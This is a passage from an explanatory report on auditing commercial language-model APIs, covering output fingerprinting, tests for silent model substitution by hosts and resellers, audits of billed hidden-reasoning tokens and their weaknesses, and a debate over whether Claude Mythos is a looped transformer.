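They didn't have an efficient way to recognise the third case, but the general idea worked on Pythia-70m, a small open model whose developers had saved copies at many points during training. An output from the copy saved at step 120,000 fitted the surface of that copy, but not those of the copies saved just before and after it. An auditor could also use this test to catch a company secretly selling someone else's open model in breach of its licence, though the company could avoid detection by retraining the model a little.

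Anyone who has mapped a model's surface can also fake its outputs by adjusting another model's outputs until they lie on that surface, so fitting the surface doesn't prove that an output is genuine. Finlayson and colleagues proposed a stricter test in their 2025 paper. Because the model rescales the hidden list to a nearly fixed length, the toy model's a and b would lie on a circle. W stretches that circle into an ellipse within the sheet, and genuine outputs lie on that ellipse. A real model has the same kind of ellipse in thousands of dimensions.

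Forging outputs on the ellipse seems to require working out its shape first, which is much harder than mapping the flat surface. The team estimated that just collecting the necessary outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo would cost about $150,000. For a typical model with 70 billion parameters, calculating the ellipse from those outputs would take thousands of years on their hardware. They imagined a law requiring providers to give the ellipse to a trusted third party. If a user sued over a harmful answer and the company denied that its model had produced it, the third party could check.

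Both tests need log probabilities for far more tokens than any major provider now lists. In late 2026, OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* still includes logit bias and up to 20 alternatives per token, with a warning that support varies by model. That is more than Ellis and colleagues described when they wrote that most providers had removed logit bias. But the bias no longer affects the log probabilities, and 20 are too few to map a surface with thousands of dimensions the way the two teams did in 2024. Ellis and colleagues later made a rougher estimate of width from just one log probability per token.

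If a model still returns log probabilities, a customer can see when they change for a given prompt, but can't tell from them whether the model was retrained or given new instructions. Small changes may reflect only rounding, which varies with batch size. OpenAI's API used to help customers watch for changes more directly by sending a system fingerprint with each answer, a code that identified the configuration the model was running on. OpenAI now marks that field as deprecated.

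## Checking which model is answering, 2024 to 2026

Many customers care more about whether they are getting the model they pay for than about its width. Several companies host the same open models, such as Meta's Llama, and compete on price. A host can save money by answering with a smaller model or by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits to use less memory. Closed models have resellers, which could charge for GPT-5 but send the question to a cheaper model.

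### Comparing two batches of answers

A single answer is weak evidence of which model produced it, because the same model can answer the same question in many ways. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) instead compares batches of answers using a standard statistical tool, the two-sample test. An auditor sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to the service and to a trusted reference copy of the model, which anyone with enough hardware can run if the weights are public. The auditor then tests whether both batches of answers could have come from the same distribution.

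To measure how far apart the batches are, the researchers line up two answers to the same prompt and count the positions where they have the same token. They average these counts and compute:

distance = (matches within the reference batch) + (matches within the service's batch) − 2 × (matches between the batches)

Suppose two reference answers match at 10 of 50 positions on average. If the service runs the same model, its answers should also match each other and the reference answers at about 10 positions, which gives a distance of about 10 + 10 − (2 × 10) = 0. A different model's answers might match each other at 12 positions but match the reference answers at only 6, which gives 10 + 12 − (2 × 6) = 10.

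Two batches of answers from the same model will also differ slightly by chance. To allow for this, the auditor can pool all the answers, split them randomly into two groups, compute the distance between the groups, and repeat this many times. If the distance between the original batches is larger than 95% of these random distances, the auditor concludes that the service differs from the reference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

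A test's power is its chance of detecting a real difference. With 25 prompts and 10 answers to each, the median power was 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions of five open models. (Watermarking plants a hidden statistical pattern in the text.) These trials compared tokens, however, and many services return only text, so the auditor has to compare characters instead. That is harder, as the results for Llama-3.1 8B show:

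| What the service runs instead of Llama-3.1 8B | Power |
|---|---|
| OLMo 7B or GPT-4o mini, from other developers | 100% |
| Llama-3 8B, its predecessor | 76% |
| Llama-3.1 70B, its larger sibling | 75% |
| The same model, watermarked | 32% |
| The same model at 4 bits per weight | 100% |
| The same model at 8 bits per weight | 7% |

The test flagged the 8-bit version barely more often than it would flag the genuine model.

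In summer 2024 the researchers audited 31 endpoints, each serving one Llama model from one of nine hosting companies. They accepted an endpoint if its answers were consistent with Meta's published weights at either of two common levels of precision. Eleven failed, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon's. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

Perplexity's Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, but that doesn't mean Perplexity was running another company's model. Its three sample continuations of an entry for a book of interviews all gave the same publisher and year, while three from the reference copy differed from one another. A lower temperature could have made Perplexity's answers less varied. Passing the tests also doesn't guarantee that a provider is serving unmodified weights. Together.ai, which Liang co-founded, disclosed that it used quantization,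 and its endpoints passed every test.

### What text-only tests miss

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested how well these methods work against a host trying to avoid detection. They trained classifiers on 10,000 answers per model version to tell four open models from their 8-bit copies. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, no better than chance, although in earlier research the same kind of classifier told different models apart about 98% of the time. Benchmarks were not much help either, since Llama-3 70B scored 78.2% on a broad test of knowledge and its compressed copy scored 77.8%, while the copy did better on a set of hard science questions. If a user asks the model for its name, the host can easily defeat the check by adding a hidden instruction to give a different one.

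In their experiments, the two-sample test also did badly on small models, detecting 8-bit copies less than 20% of the time. It worked better on 70-billion-parameter models, but when 20% of the answers came from the compressed copy and the rest were genuine, its detection rate fell to about 5%, the same as its false alarm rate.

The formula explains why the power falls so quickly. If a host sends a fraction q of requests to a substitute, the average difference between its answers and the reference shrinks in proportion to q. The distance is a squared quantity, so it shrinks in proportion to q²:

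distance with partial substitution = q² × distance with full substitution

When a host substitutes another model on 20% of requests, 4% of the original distance remains, and at 10% of requests, 1% remains. A host that cheats on one request in ten gives up most of the savings but becomes very hard to catch this way.

*API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual answers that the claimed model would be unlikely to write. An honest host's choice of temperature or hidden instructions tends to shift all the answers together, whereas occasionally substituting another model produces a few unusual ones. Rival tests that allowed for the same range of honest settings had no power to detect substitution in 10% of 200 requests. An audit costs less than 16 cents in API charges, but the auditor has to score every answer with a local copy of the claimed model, so the method suits open models.

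Log probabilities make small changes much easier to detect. Suppose one version of a model gives "Paris" a 92% chance as the next word and a compressed version gives it 90%. An auditor who sees only the chosen word would need about 3,200 answers from each version for an 80% chance of noticing the difference. With log probabilities, a single answer from each version shows −0.083 for the first and −0.105 for the compressed one. The auditor still needs a few repeats, because rounding makes the numbers fluctuate slightly.

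In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues averaged out the fluctuation. They requested a single token of output many times in each of two periods and compared the average log probabilities. They tested this method and Model Equality Testing on 290 altered versions of five small open models, and scored each by how often it ranked an altered model as more suspicious than an unaltered one. Their method scored 0.915 and Model Equality Testing scored 0.670, while guessing would score 0.5. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly checks would cost 14 cents with log probabilities and $146 with Model Equality Testing.

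However, Chauvin and colleagues could get log probabilities from only 23% of the endpoints they reached on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to models from many companies. A dishonest host could also recognise an auditor's requests and send just those to the genuine model.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that gets much of the same sensitivity from text alone. It uses inputs on which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely output, so a slight change to the weights can change which one the model produces. The method did about as well as the best ones using log probabilities, at a thirtieth of the cost of existing methods.

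### Gateways and resellers

An auditor who suspects a reseller of GPT-5 can use OpenAI's own API as the reference, since nobody outside OpenAI can run a reference copy of the model. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to ten commercial gateways, which sell access to several companies' models through one account. Lin, Wan and colleagues presented the study at the Internet Measurement Conference in October 2026.

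Their method, a form of fingerprinting, identifies a model by habits in its answers. They asked 24 models 55 questions, 12 times each, through the developers' own APIs and recorded features such as whether the answer was right, how many steps the reasoning had, and whether it contained mathematical notation. Classifiers trained on these features scored an average of 0.968 out of 1 on a measure that counts both missed and false identifications. When tested on five models that weren't in the training data, none of the classifiers matched any of them to a model that was.

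Results for the gateways varied widely. The classifier recognised 97% of answers from OpenAI's own GPT-5 as GPT-5. Five of the nine gateways offering that model scored 89% or more, but the other four scored 71%, 48%, 35% and 13%. For GPT-4o, the gateways ranged from 47% to 95%, compared with 98% for OpenAI. One gateway scored 86% on GPT-4o and 35% on GPT-5, so a customer who checked only one of the models there would have learned little about the other.

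These figures are the share of answers that a classifier attributed to the right model, which may differ from the share that model actually produced. A gateway that adds its own instructions could lower its score without switching models, though that seems unlikely to explain a score of 13%. The researchers' memory tests, in conversations of 25 turns, were similarly ambiguous. OpenAI's GPT-4o still recalled the user's details at the last check in all five runs, while one gateway's version did so in two. The gateway might have used a weaker model or silently dropped the start of the conversation. Overcharging was a separate problem, since the classifier recognised 92% of the GPT-5 answers from the gateway that billed 63% more than its published prices implied.

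Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied shadow APIs, which are unofficial services that resell closed models, often to customers in countries where the developers don't sell them. They found 17 of these services used in 187 academic papers. If a service ran the wrong model, published results about GPT-5 might describe a different model. The researchers fingerprinted eight models at each of three services. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 matched a different model from the one advertised, and two sold as GPT-5 looked more like GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

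To check their tools, the researchers set up their own honest and dishonest endpoints. The fingerprinting method wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions, while Model Equality Testing missed 19%. At a 3% false alarm rate, 24 honest endpoints should produce about one mismatch, so 11 mismatches are strong evidence that something was wrong. They are weaker evidence of fraud in each case. One supposed GPT-4o mini matched the full GPT-4o and one supposed GPT-5 mini matched GPT-5, and a cheating reseller would be unlikely to substitute a more expensive model.

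Gemini 2.5 Flash's fingerprint matched at all three services, yet it answered only about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% through Google's API. The services may have been running the right model with settings that badly hurt its performance, or the fingerprint may have been wrong. Zhang and colleagues treat a difference in performance as evidence that something differs, but not as evidence of the cause.

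Fingerprinting has continued to improve. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tested every pairing of 16 models and, with 250 requests each, detected all 240 cases in which one model fully replaced another, even within one developer's family of models. *AgentProv* (2026) distinguished all 630 pairs of models it tested by looking at which software tools each model selects and ignoring the wording. But resellers can adapt. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites a demonstration that someone can train a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint.

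### When the developer is the suspect

Checks that use the official API as a trusted reference don't work when the suspect is the company that runs it, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The auditor can then only compare the service's answers with its earlier ones. If Friday's answers differ from Monday's, something changed, but the company may have degraded the model or repaired one that was already faulty on Monday. It also isn't obvious which version counts as genuine. A dated model name suggests that the weights will stay the same, but gives little information about the hidden instructions, the amount of reasoning or the software that runs the model.

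Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months in 2025 and detected 37 likely changes. None were at OpenAI, and 34 affected open models. In one case, the probabilities stayed the same but the tokens attached to them changed, which probably meant a minor fix to the software that converts tokens to text. In most cases, the method could not distinguish new weights from new hardware or software. The researchers asked four of the companies about earlier suspected changes. Two never replied, and the other two said they couldn't share details.

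Anthropic has been more forthcoming. After customers complained in August 2025 that its Claude models had got worse, it opened a public incident, recorded in *Model output quality* (2025), and published an explanation on September 17. According to InfoQ (2025), Anthropic blamed three overlapping bugs. One sent requests to the wrong servers, affecting 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. Another corrupted the output on some chips, and the third came from an error in the software that prepares the model's code for those chips. Willison (2025) quotes the company saying that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load.

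An outsider with a good enough test could have detected that Claude had changed, though this would have been difficult for the routing bug. With 16% of requests affected, the distance in a two-sample test would be less than 3% of what it would be if the bug affected every request. No such test could have shown whether the cause was a bug or a deliberate attempt to save money. Anthropic's engineers could determine the cause because they had the servers' records and code.

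Customers complained again in early 2026, this time mostly about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Fortune (2026) reported that a senior AI executive at the chip company AMD had called it "unusable for complex engineering tasks," and that some users felt the company had gaslit them. In April Anthropic traced the decline to three changes in its products, none of which replaced the model, as Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains:

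| Date | What Anthropic changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| March 4 | Lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium | Users found Claude less intelligent |
| March 26 | Tried to delete old reasoning once after an idle hour, but a bug deleted it on every later turn | Claude became forgetful and repetitive |
| April 16 | Added an instruction to keep answers short | Scores fell 3% on one of the company's tests |

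Anthropic said its API was unaffected. If so, an outsider running a two-sample test on the API would have found nothing wrong while Claude Code's users were complaining. Even Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce the problems at first, and the company took more than a week to find the bug.

Outsiders can more easily check the claim that the API did not change than the explanation of what went wrong in Claude Code. Anyone who had saved a large batch of API answers in February could have collected another in April and compared them. A clear difference would have cast doubt on Anthropic's account, though it might only have reflected new hardware. Finding no difference would have supported the account, at least for changes large enough to detect.

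### Silent and declared switches

Companies sometimes deliberately switch models for particular requests. *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026) describes how a user of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, noticed in February 2026 that it had become slower and felt different. The user turned on detailed logs and found that GPT-5.2 was answering instead of GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI was rerouting some users whose activity had triggered its cybersecurity checks, and *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's plan to start notifying them. The user didn't need statistics to identify the model because the server's response included the model's name.

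Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, would have been much harder to catch. The company had decided to weaken the model's help with building other advanced AI models, without telling the user. Fable 5 "will not fall back to a different model" for these requests, according to the system card, the document describing its safety testing (quoted in Willison, 2026). An auditor therefore had no second model's fingerprint to look for.

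Anthropic expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic. A random sample of 250 requests would have about a 7% chance of including even one affected request. An auditor who knew which topics to ask about could do better, but would still have no unrestricted copy of Fable 5 for comparison. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the public learned of the restriction because Anthropic had disclosed it in the 319-page system card. The company apologised and dropped the secrecy the day after the release, following an outcry from AI researchers. It told Fortune (2026) that requests flagged for this reason would now visibly go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

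Anthropic now describes its switching rules on a public help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*. When a safety check blocks a request to Fable 5 or 5.1 in one of Anthropic's apps, an Opus model normally answers instead, with a notice and a label naming the model. The checks also read files and search results, so text the customer never typed can trigger a switch. On the API, Anthropic switches models only if the customer has set this up in advance. Otherwise, it returns a code showing that it stopped the request.

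## Auditing bills for hidden reasoning, 2024 to 2026

A customer who has confirmed which model is answering still has to trust the company's token count. This became a problem in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini and began charging for reasoning that customers couldn't read. OpenAI suggested leaving room for around 25,000 reasoning tokens, as Willison noted in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* (2024). *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills*, by Sun and colleagues, lists o1's price as $60 per million tokens, so using all 25,000 would cost $1.50.

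Sun and colleagues also measured the ratio of hidden reasoning tokens to answer tokens. It was about 39 for o1, 46 for o3-mini, and 25 for both o3 and o4-mini. Even at the lowest ratio, the customer can see only about 4% of the billed output tokens.

Companies hide the reasoning partly to keep competitors from training their own models on it, so Sun and colleagues called for audits that would not reveal it.

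### What an overcount would cost

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still charge for the full reasoning in late 2026, though Anthropic's *Steering thinking* says customers don't pay extra for the summary of it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* warns that a request can reach its token limit while the model is still reasoning, in which case the customer pays for the reasoning and may get no answer.

The leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, now both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (OpenAI, *Flagship models*; Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2*). The table shows the bill for a 500-token prompt and a 300-token answer, assuming 25 reasoning tokens for each answer token. The last column shows the bill if the provider overcounts the reasoning tokens by 20%.

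| Item | Actual tokens | Correct charge | Charge with overcount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 500 | $0.004 | $0.004 |
| Answer | 300 | $0.012 | $0.012 |
| Hidden reasoning | 7,500 | $0.300 | $0.360 |
| Total | 8,300 | $0.316 | $0.376 |

The overcount adds 6 cents, or 19%, to the bill. A company that sends 100,000 such requests a month would pay $37,600 instead of $31,600. It could recount the tokens in the prompts and answers, but they make up only 1.6 cents of the correct 31.6-cent charge. For the other 30 cents, which covers hidden reasoning, the company has only the provider's usage record. Researchers rely on the same record when they take a reported zero as evidence that a model wrote no reasoning.

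Hidden tokens can also add to later bills. By default, Anthropic's newest models keep the reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation, and the company bills it again as input. With Claude Fable 5.2, those 7,500 tokens would add 6 cents to the next turn at the full input price, or 0.15 cents if the server can reuse its stored work on them.

Customers have one firm protection: a cap on a request's total output, including the reasoning. If the cap is 10,000 tokens and the bill shows 12,000, something is wrong. But the cap can't expose a provider that reports 9,000 tokens when the model generated 7,500.

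The simplest way to inflate a bill is to report more reasoning than the model did. Sun and colleagues point out that a provider expecting an audit could instead pad its record of the reasoning with filler that takes little compute to produce. They also worry that services running several AI agents on one task could overstate how often the agents called a model or a tool. In 2025 the agent company Manus sold 1,900 credits for $19 a month, enough for two or three complex tasks. Customers of such services can rarely work out what a single task cost.

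### Checking a commitment

In *CoIn* (2025), Sun, Wang and colleagues proposed that a trusted third party check the provider's count of hidden reasoning tokens without reading them. The auditor sees the prompt, the answer and the bill, but can't query the model. The provider has to cooperate by recording the hidden tokens in a form it can't later change.

To fingerprint each token of the reasoning, the provider first cuts the reasoning into blocks of, say, 256 tokens. It then runs a program chosen by the auditor that turns each token and each block into an embedding, a list of numbers that roughly captures the meaning of the text. A token's fingerprint consists of its own embedding and its block's embedding.

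Next, the provider puts each fingerprint through a hash function, which turns any data into a short code. Finding different data with the same code is practically impossible. The provider joins the codes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until one code is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and the last code commits the provider to every fingerprint in it.

A customer who doubts a bill picks some blocks, and the auditor asks the provider for the fingerprints of a few random tokens in each. The provider must also supply the codes needed to recompute the final code in the tree. For a tree of 8,192 tokens, that means 13 codes per fingerprint. If the provider has altered a fingerprint since committing to the final code, the auditor's result won't match the committed one.

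This catches a provider that only writes a larger number on the bill, because the provider won't have enough fingerprints. A provider could still add filler before building the tree, so CoIn also checks whether the content makes sense. One small neural network scores how well the sampled tokens fit their block, and another scores how relevant the block is to the answer. The audit starts with 30% of the blocks and adds more if the scores are too low. If the provider still hasn't passed after the last block, CoIn flags it, and the customer can ask it to justify the charge by disclosing the reasoning.

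The researchers tested this on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, an open model, after adding several kinds of fake tokens. The best version detected up to 94.7% of inflated responses on average, but only when there were three fake tokens for every real one. That ratio would quadruple a customer's reasoning charges, which the customer might well notice without an audit. When 10% of the tokens were fake, the detection rate was 40.1%.

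Sun and colleagues respond that a provider has less incentive to cheat when a small overcount gains it so little. This is true of a single request, but the gains add up when large customers send millions of them. A small overcount is also less likely to raise suspicion, so a provider that wanted to cheat without being caught would probably overcount by 10% rather than 300%.

Auditing many responses would help detect fake tokens. If each of ten responses contained 10% fake tokens, the audit would have a better than 99% chance of flagging at least one response. But honest responses can fail too, and the network that compares blocks with answers wrongly rejected about 12% of genuine samples. If, for illustration, 10% of honest responses failed the whole audit, ten honest responses would have a 65% chance of producing at least one flag. The auditor would therefore have to compare how often a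 provider's responses fail with a good estimate of how often an honest provider's do.

Honest responses fail the audit partly because real reasoning wanders. A model may use hundreds of tokens on an approach that it later drops, and those tokens take as much computation to produce as any others. When the researchers showed a language model genuine blocks that their network had rejected, along with the answer, the language model also misjudged 36.7% of them.

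### Predicting the length

Some of the same researchers soon proposed a method that needs no commitment. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) objected that cryptographic checks offer little assurance when the provider controls the whole process and can choose what to reveal. Their system, PALACE, estimates the number of hidden tokens from the prompt and the answer, and flags the reported count if it is too far from the estimate.

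PALACE makes the estimate with a small language model trained on examples whose reasoning length is known. A separate program first sorts each prompt into mathematics, coding, medicine or general questions, and PALACE then loads a version tuned for that subject. The table shows the results with a 3-billion-parameter model.

| Subject | Estimates within 33% of the true count | Average error per response | Error in the total |
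|---|---|---|---|
| General | 87.3% | 17.8% | 6.3% |
| Mathematics | 62.4% | 30.6% | 6.7% |
| Coding | 59.9% | 34.8% | 5.6% |
| Medicine | 59.1% | 34.1% | 13.6% |

Using the text of the prompt and answer clearly improves the estimates. On mathematics, a simpler model that used only their lengths came within 33% of the reasoning token count just 27% of the time. The high score on general questions is probably due partly to their needing similar amounts of reasoning. About three-fifths of them took between 500 and 1,100 reasoning tokens, while the same share of the mathematics problems took between 2,000 and 10,000.

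A 20% overcount on one response would be hard for PALACE to catch. If it correctly estimated 7,500 tokens and allowed a 33% margin, it would accept a report of 9,000. Overcounting is easier to catch in a month's total, because PALACE's high and low estimates partly cancel out. A 20% overcount on every request would be about three times PALACE's error in the total for mathematics, though not much more than its error for medicine.

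That comparison assumes that the errors stay about the same size on a closed model, which Wang and colleagues did not test. Their data came from DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model trained on its output. To audit a company such as OpenAI, they would need it to release sample prompts, reasoning and answers, and they would need some way to verify that its models had produced them. Even a small release would include the kind of reasoning text that companies are trying to keep from competitors. The samples would also go out of date whenever the company released a model that reasons for longer.

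### The proxy gap

Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Token Inflation*, found that a dishonest provider could get past CoIn, PALACE and a third audit, by Velasco and colleagues. Hoque and colleagues attribute this to what they call the proxy gap between what an auditor wants to verify and what the evidence can establish.

CoIn is meant to check whether the model generated the committed tokens while answering the question, but its evidence shows only that the provider committed to certain text and that the text seems relevant. The provider chooses the text and can run the auditor's checks on it beforehand. Hoque and colleagues found several ways to exploit this. The most effective inflated the token count by 1,469% on average without detection, enough to turn a $100 charge for reasoning into $1,569.

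PALACE provides an estimate, and the same prompt and answer can follow from a short chain of thought or a long one. The provider also influences the estimate, since it writes the answer and supplies the training data. Rewording the answers raised the estimates by 30% on average, enough to hide a 20% overcount. Tampering with the training data raised them by 247% in the cases the researchers targeted.

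Velasco and colleagues designed their audit for services that show the full reasoning. Even then, the customer can't be sure of the token count, because the same text can be split into tokens in different ways. For example, a model might produce "unhelpful" as one token or as "un" and "helpful". A provider could therefore bill for more tokens than the model produced without changing the text.

For each response, the auditor estimates the likely number of tokens and compares it with the number the provider reported. It combines the differences over many responses into a running score and flags the provider if the score exceeds 20. In theory, an honest provider has at most a 5% chance of ever being flagged. But the score can stay low while the number of overcharged tokens rises. The estimates also tended to be too high on real reasoning, which made honest reports look like undercounts and let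 a provider add more tokens without being flagged. Hoque and colleagues inflated the total token count by 51% over 1,000 responses without triggering a flag.

| Audit | Evidence | What remains unproven | Inflation achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoIn | The committed text seems relevant | The model generated it while answering | 1,469% |
| PALACE | The count is close to an estimate | The count is correct | 247% |
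| Velasco and colleagues | The running score stays below a limit | Each count is correct | 51% |

The largest figure probably overstates the danger for long reasoning. The CoIn tests used responses with two to seven blocks, or roughly 500 to 1,800 tokens, and shorter responses generally allowed more inflation relative to their length. A customer would also probably notice a charge nearly sixteen times too high. The 51% result is more troubling because those customers could read every word of the reasoning. Publishing the chain of thought would make bills easier to check, but would not be enough to verify them.

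Auditors can make cheating harder by keeping part of the test secret until the provider has committed itself. When the CoIn auditor switched to a new scoring network after the commitment, the share of fabricated blocks that passed fell from 73% to at most 28%. For PALACE, the auditor could collect training data from independent sources, though the provider would still write the answers.

Hoque and colleagues think that a real solution has to tie the token count to evidence the provider doesn't control. One option is a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that can run a program and sign the result so that others can detect tampering. It could count the tokens and issue a signed receipt, which would settle the dispute over how to split visible text. But with hidden reasoning, the provider could give the counting program text that the model never generated and still get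 a valid receipt. To prevent this, the signature would have to cover the running of the model itself, or a third party would have to run the model again. The researchers did not build any of these systems, and they don't claim that a reliable audit is impossible.

### Evidence of actual overcharging

These papers all show that providers could overcharge for hidden reasoning, but none reports that any provider has done so. The researchers simulated the overcharging using public collections of reasoning from open models.

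The known mistakes in usage records don't suggest a scheme to overcharge either, because the missing count in *Batch Prediction* and Groq's zero counts both understated the amount of reasoning.

There is also some evidence that the reported token counts are accurate. The Chinese technology outlet Leiphone reported in *GPT、Claude 遭遇窃听门* (2026) ("GPT and Claude hit by eavesdropping scandal") that researchers had recovered hidden reasoning from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google services, and that its length closely matched those counts.

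A provider would take a considerable risk by inflating its token counts, because its own logs would contain the true numbers and an employee could reveal them. A false token costs nothing to produce, though, so almost all of the extra charge would be profit. Customers can reasonably think systematic overcharging by a major provider is unlikely, but they can't confirm this from their bills.

### Real tokens that the customer didn't need

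A provider could also increase its revenue by making the model reason for longer than necessary. Sun and colleagues count this as inflation, and give the example of a provider that secretly tells its model to think in as many steps as it can. Hoque and colleagues exclude it and regard it as a question of efficiency, because the provider did the computation and the count is correct.

CoIn would probably accept the extra reasoning in such a case if it was relevant to the answer, but PALACE might flag it for being longer than expected, even though every token was real. An auditor who used PALACE would then need other evidence to tell whether the count was false or the reasoning was just wordy.

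Bills can also rise for legitimate reasons. AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, a guide for customers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud service, warns those moving from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Sonnet 5 that the older model reasons only on request, while the newer one reasons by default. The same request can therefore start to incur reasoning charges. A customer who saw only the higher bill might suspect an overcount, although the provider had announced the change.

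Even a perfect count can't show whether the model needed 7,500 tokens to answer the question. Customers can test this by lowering the effort setting on a sample of their requests. If the answers are just as good with 3,000 reasoning tokens, they have been paying for reasoning they didn't need.

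## The guess that Claude Mythos was a looped transformer, spring 2026

Even an accurate token count covers only the reasoning that a model writes down. Every model also computes inside the network before it produces each token, and a looped transformer can do more of this without writing anything. Researchers use the term "latent reasoning" for computation that works toward an answer but never appears as text. In April 2026, people began to argue that Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, was a looped transformer.

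The people debating Claude Mythos's design had unusually little evidence. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, for defending software against attack, so most people in the debate could not send it requests. They did have Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on April 7, which lists the model's scores on public tests.

### Running the same layers again

An ordinary transformer passes each token through every layer once. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a model with 3.5 billion parameters that reuses some of its layers. It works in three stages:

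e = P(x)

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1 to r

output = C(sᵣ)

P stands for the entry layers, which turn the tokens x into internal lists of numbers, e. R is a block of layers that the model applies r times, starting from random numbers, s₀. Each pass takes in the previous pass's result and e, and including e each time keeps the process stable. C stands for the exit layers, which turn the final result into probabilities for the next token.

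The model stores only eight layers: two entry layers, four in the block and two exit layers. With 32 loops, each token passes through 2 + (4 × 32) + 2 = 132 layers. The researchers varied the number of loops at random during training so they could run the trained model with few loops or many. The table shows its accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, and on HellaSwag.

| Loops | Layers each token passes through | SciQ | HellaSwag |
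|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 47.1% | 29.3% |
| 4 | 20 | 80.0% | 43.5% |
| 8 | 36 | 92.1% | 58.5% |
| 16 | 68 | 93.9% | 64.7% |
| 32 | 132 | 93.5% | 65.2% |

SciQ mostly requires recalling facts, and the model needed only about eight loops to do well on it. Looping mattered much more for school mathematics problems. The model solved none of them with one loop and about 35% with 32 loops.

Looping saves memory but not computation. Suppose one model runs 32 layers twice and another runs 64 different layers once, both with a width of 8,192. By the 12Ld² rule, and ignoring any separate entry and exit layers, they compare like this:

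| | 32 layers, run twice | 64 layers, run once |
|---|---|---|
| Layer passes per token | 64 | 64 |
| Distinct weights | 25.8 billion | 51.5 billion |
| Memory for the weights, at two bytes each | 52 GB | 103 GB |
| Attention data stored per token | 64 sets | 64 sets |

The last row concerns the results that a transformer stores for every earlier token so that attention can look them up later. A layer used twice needs to store results on both passes, because it receives different numbers on the second pass and so produces different results. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, explains this using Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model that runs 22 layers twice. Its developers tried sharing the stored data between passes, which halved the memory needed for that data but made the model worse.

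The two models in the table would therefore use about the same amount of compute per token. The one with 64 different layers has twice as many weights, so it can probably memorise more.

### From a test score to an architecture

On April 12 an account called God of Prompt argued on X that Mythos was a looped model, according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos vs Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4* (2026). The account credited an analysis by Chris Hayduk and a paper from the previous October, *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). That paper introduced Ouro, a family of open looped models linked to the Chinese company ByteDance. One of them runs 48 layers four times.

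The argument relied mainly on a test called GraphWalks. The prompt contains a very long list of connections between points with meaningless names, and the model has to search outward from one of them, which is called a breadth-first search. Suppose A leads to B and C, B leads to D, and C leads to E. The points exactly two steps from A are D and E, but the model can't find them until it has found B and C. Each step depends on the one before, and in theory a looped transformer could do one step per pass.

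Mythos scored 80.0% on this test, compared with 38.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, and 21.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Looping should help with tasks that need many steps in sequence, and Mythos had improved greatly on such a task, so the post concluded that Mythos might be looping. *What Does It Mean for a Model to 'Think'?*, by Wang (2026), a researcher who works on looped transformers, more cautiously called the jump consistent with looping but said this was all still speculation.

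The comparison with GPT-5.4 is weaker than it looks. Anthropic took rivals' scores from published sources but changed the test for its own models. It reworded an ambiguous instruction and gave full marks for correctly answering that no points qualified, an answer that gets zero under the original scoring. If OpenAI used the original version, some of the gap comes from the difference in scoring.

### Two scores for Opus 4.6

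Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 gives the model two scores on this test, 38.7% on all 200 problems and 61.5% on the shorter half. The shorter 100 problems are about 256,000 tokens each, and the other 100 are about a million. Anthropic also reported a score for the shorter ones alone because customers can't run the longer ones through its API. Some sources cite 61.5% instead of 38.7%, which would cut Mythos's lead from 41 points to less than 19.

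Mythos's 80.0% is for the full set, so it should be compared with Opus 4.6's full-set score of 38.7%. The public leaderboard *Graphwalks BFS >128k*, from LLM Stats, instead ranks Mythos's full-set score against Opus 4.6's score on the easier half of the problems.

The split also lets outsiders work out where Mythos improved. At the highest effort setting, Opus 4.6 scored 61.1% on the shorter problems and averaged 38.7% overall. Since the two halves are the same size, it must have scored about 16% on the longer ones. Anthropic didn't publish separate scores for Mythos, but even with a perfect score on the shorter problems, it would have needed 60% on the longer ones to average 80%. The same calculation works for a second GraphWalks task, in which the model only has to find the points that lead directly to a given point.

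| Task | Problems | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
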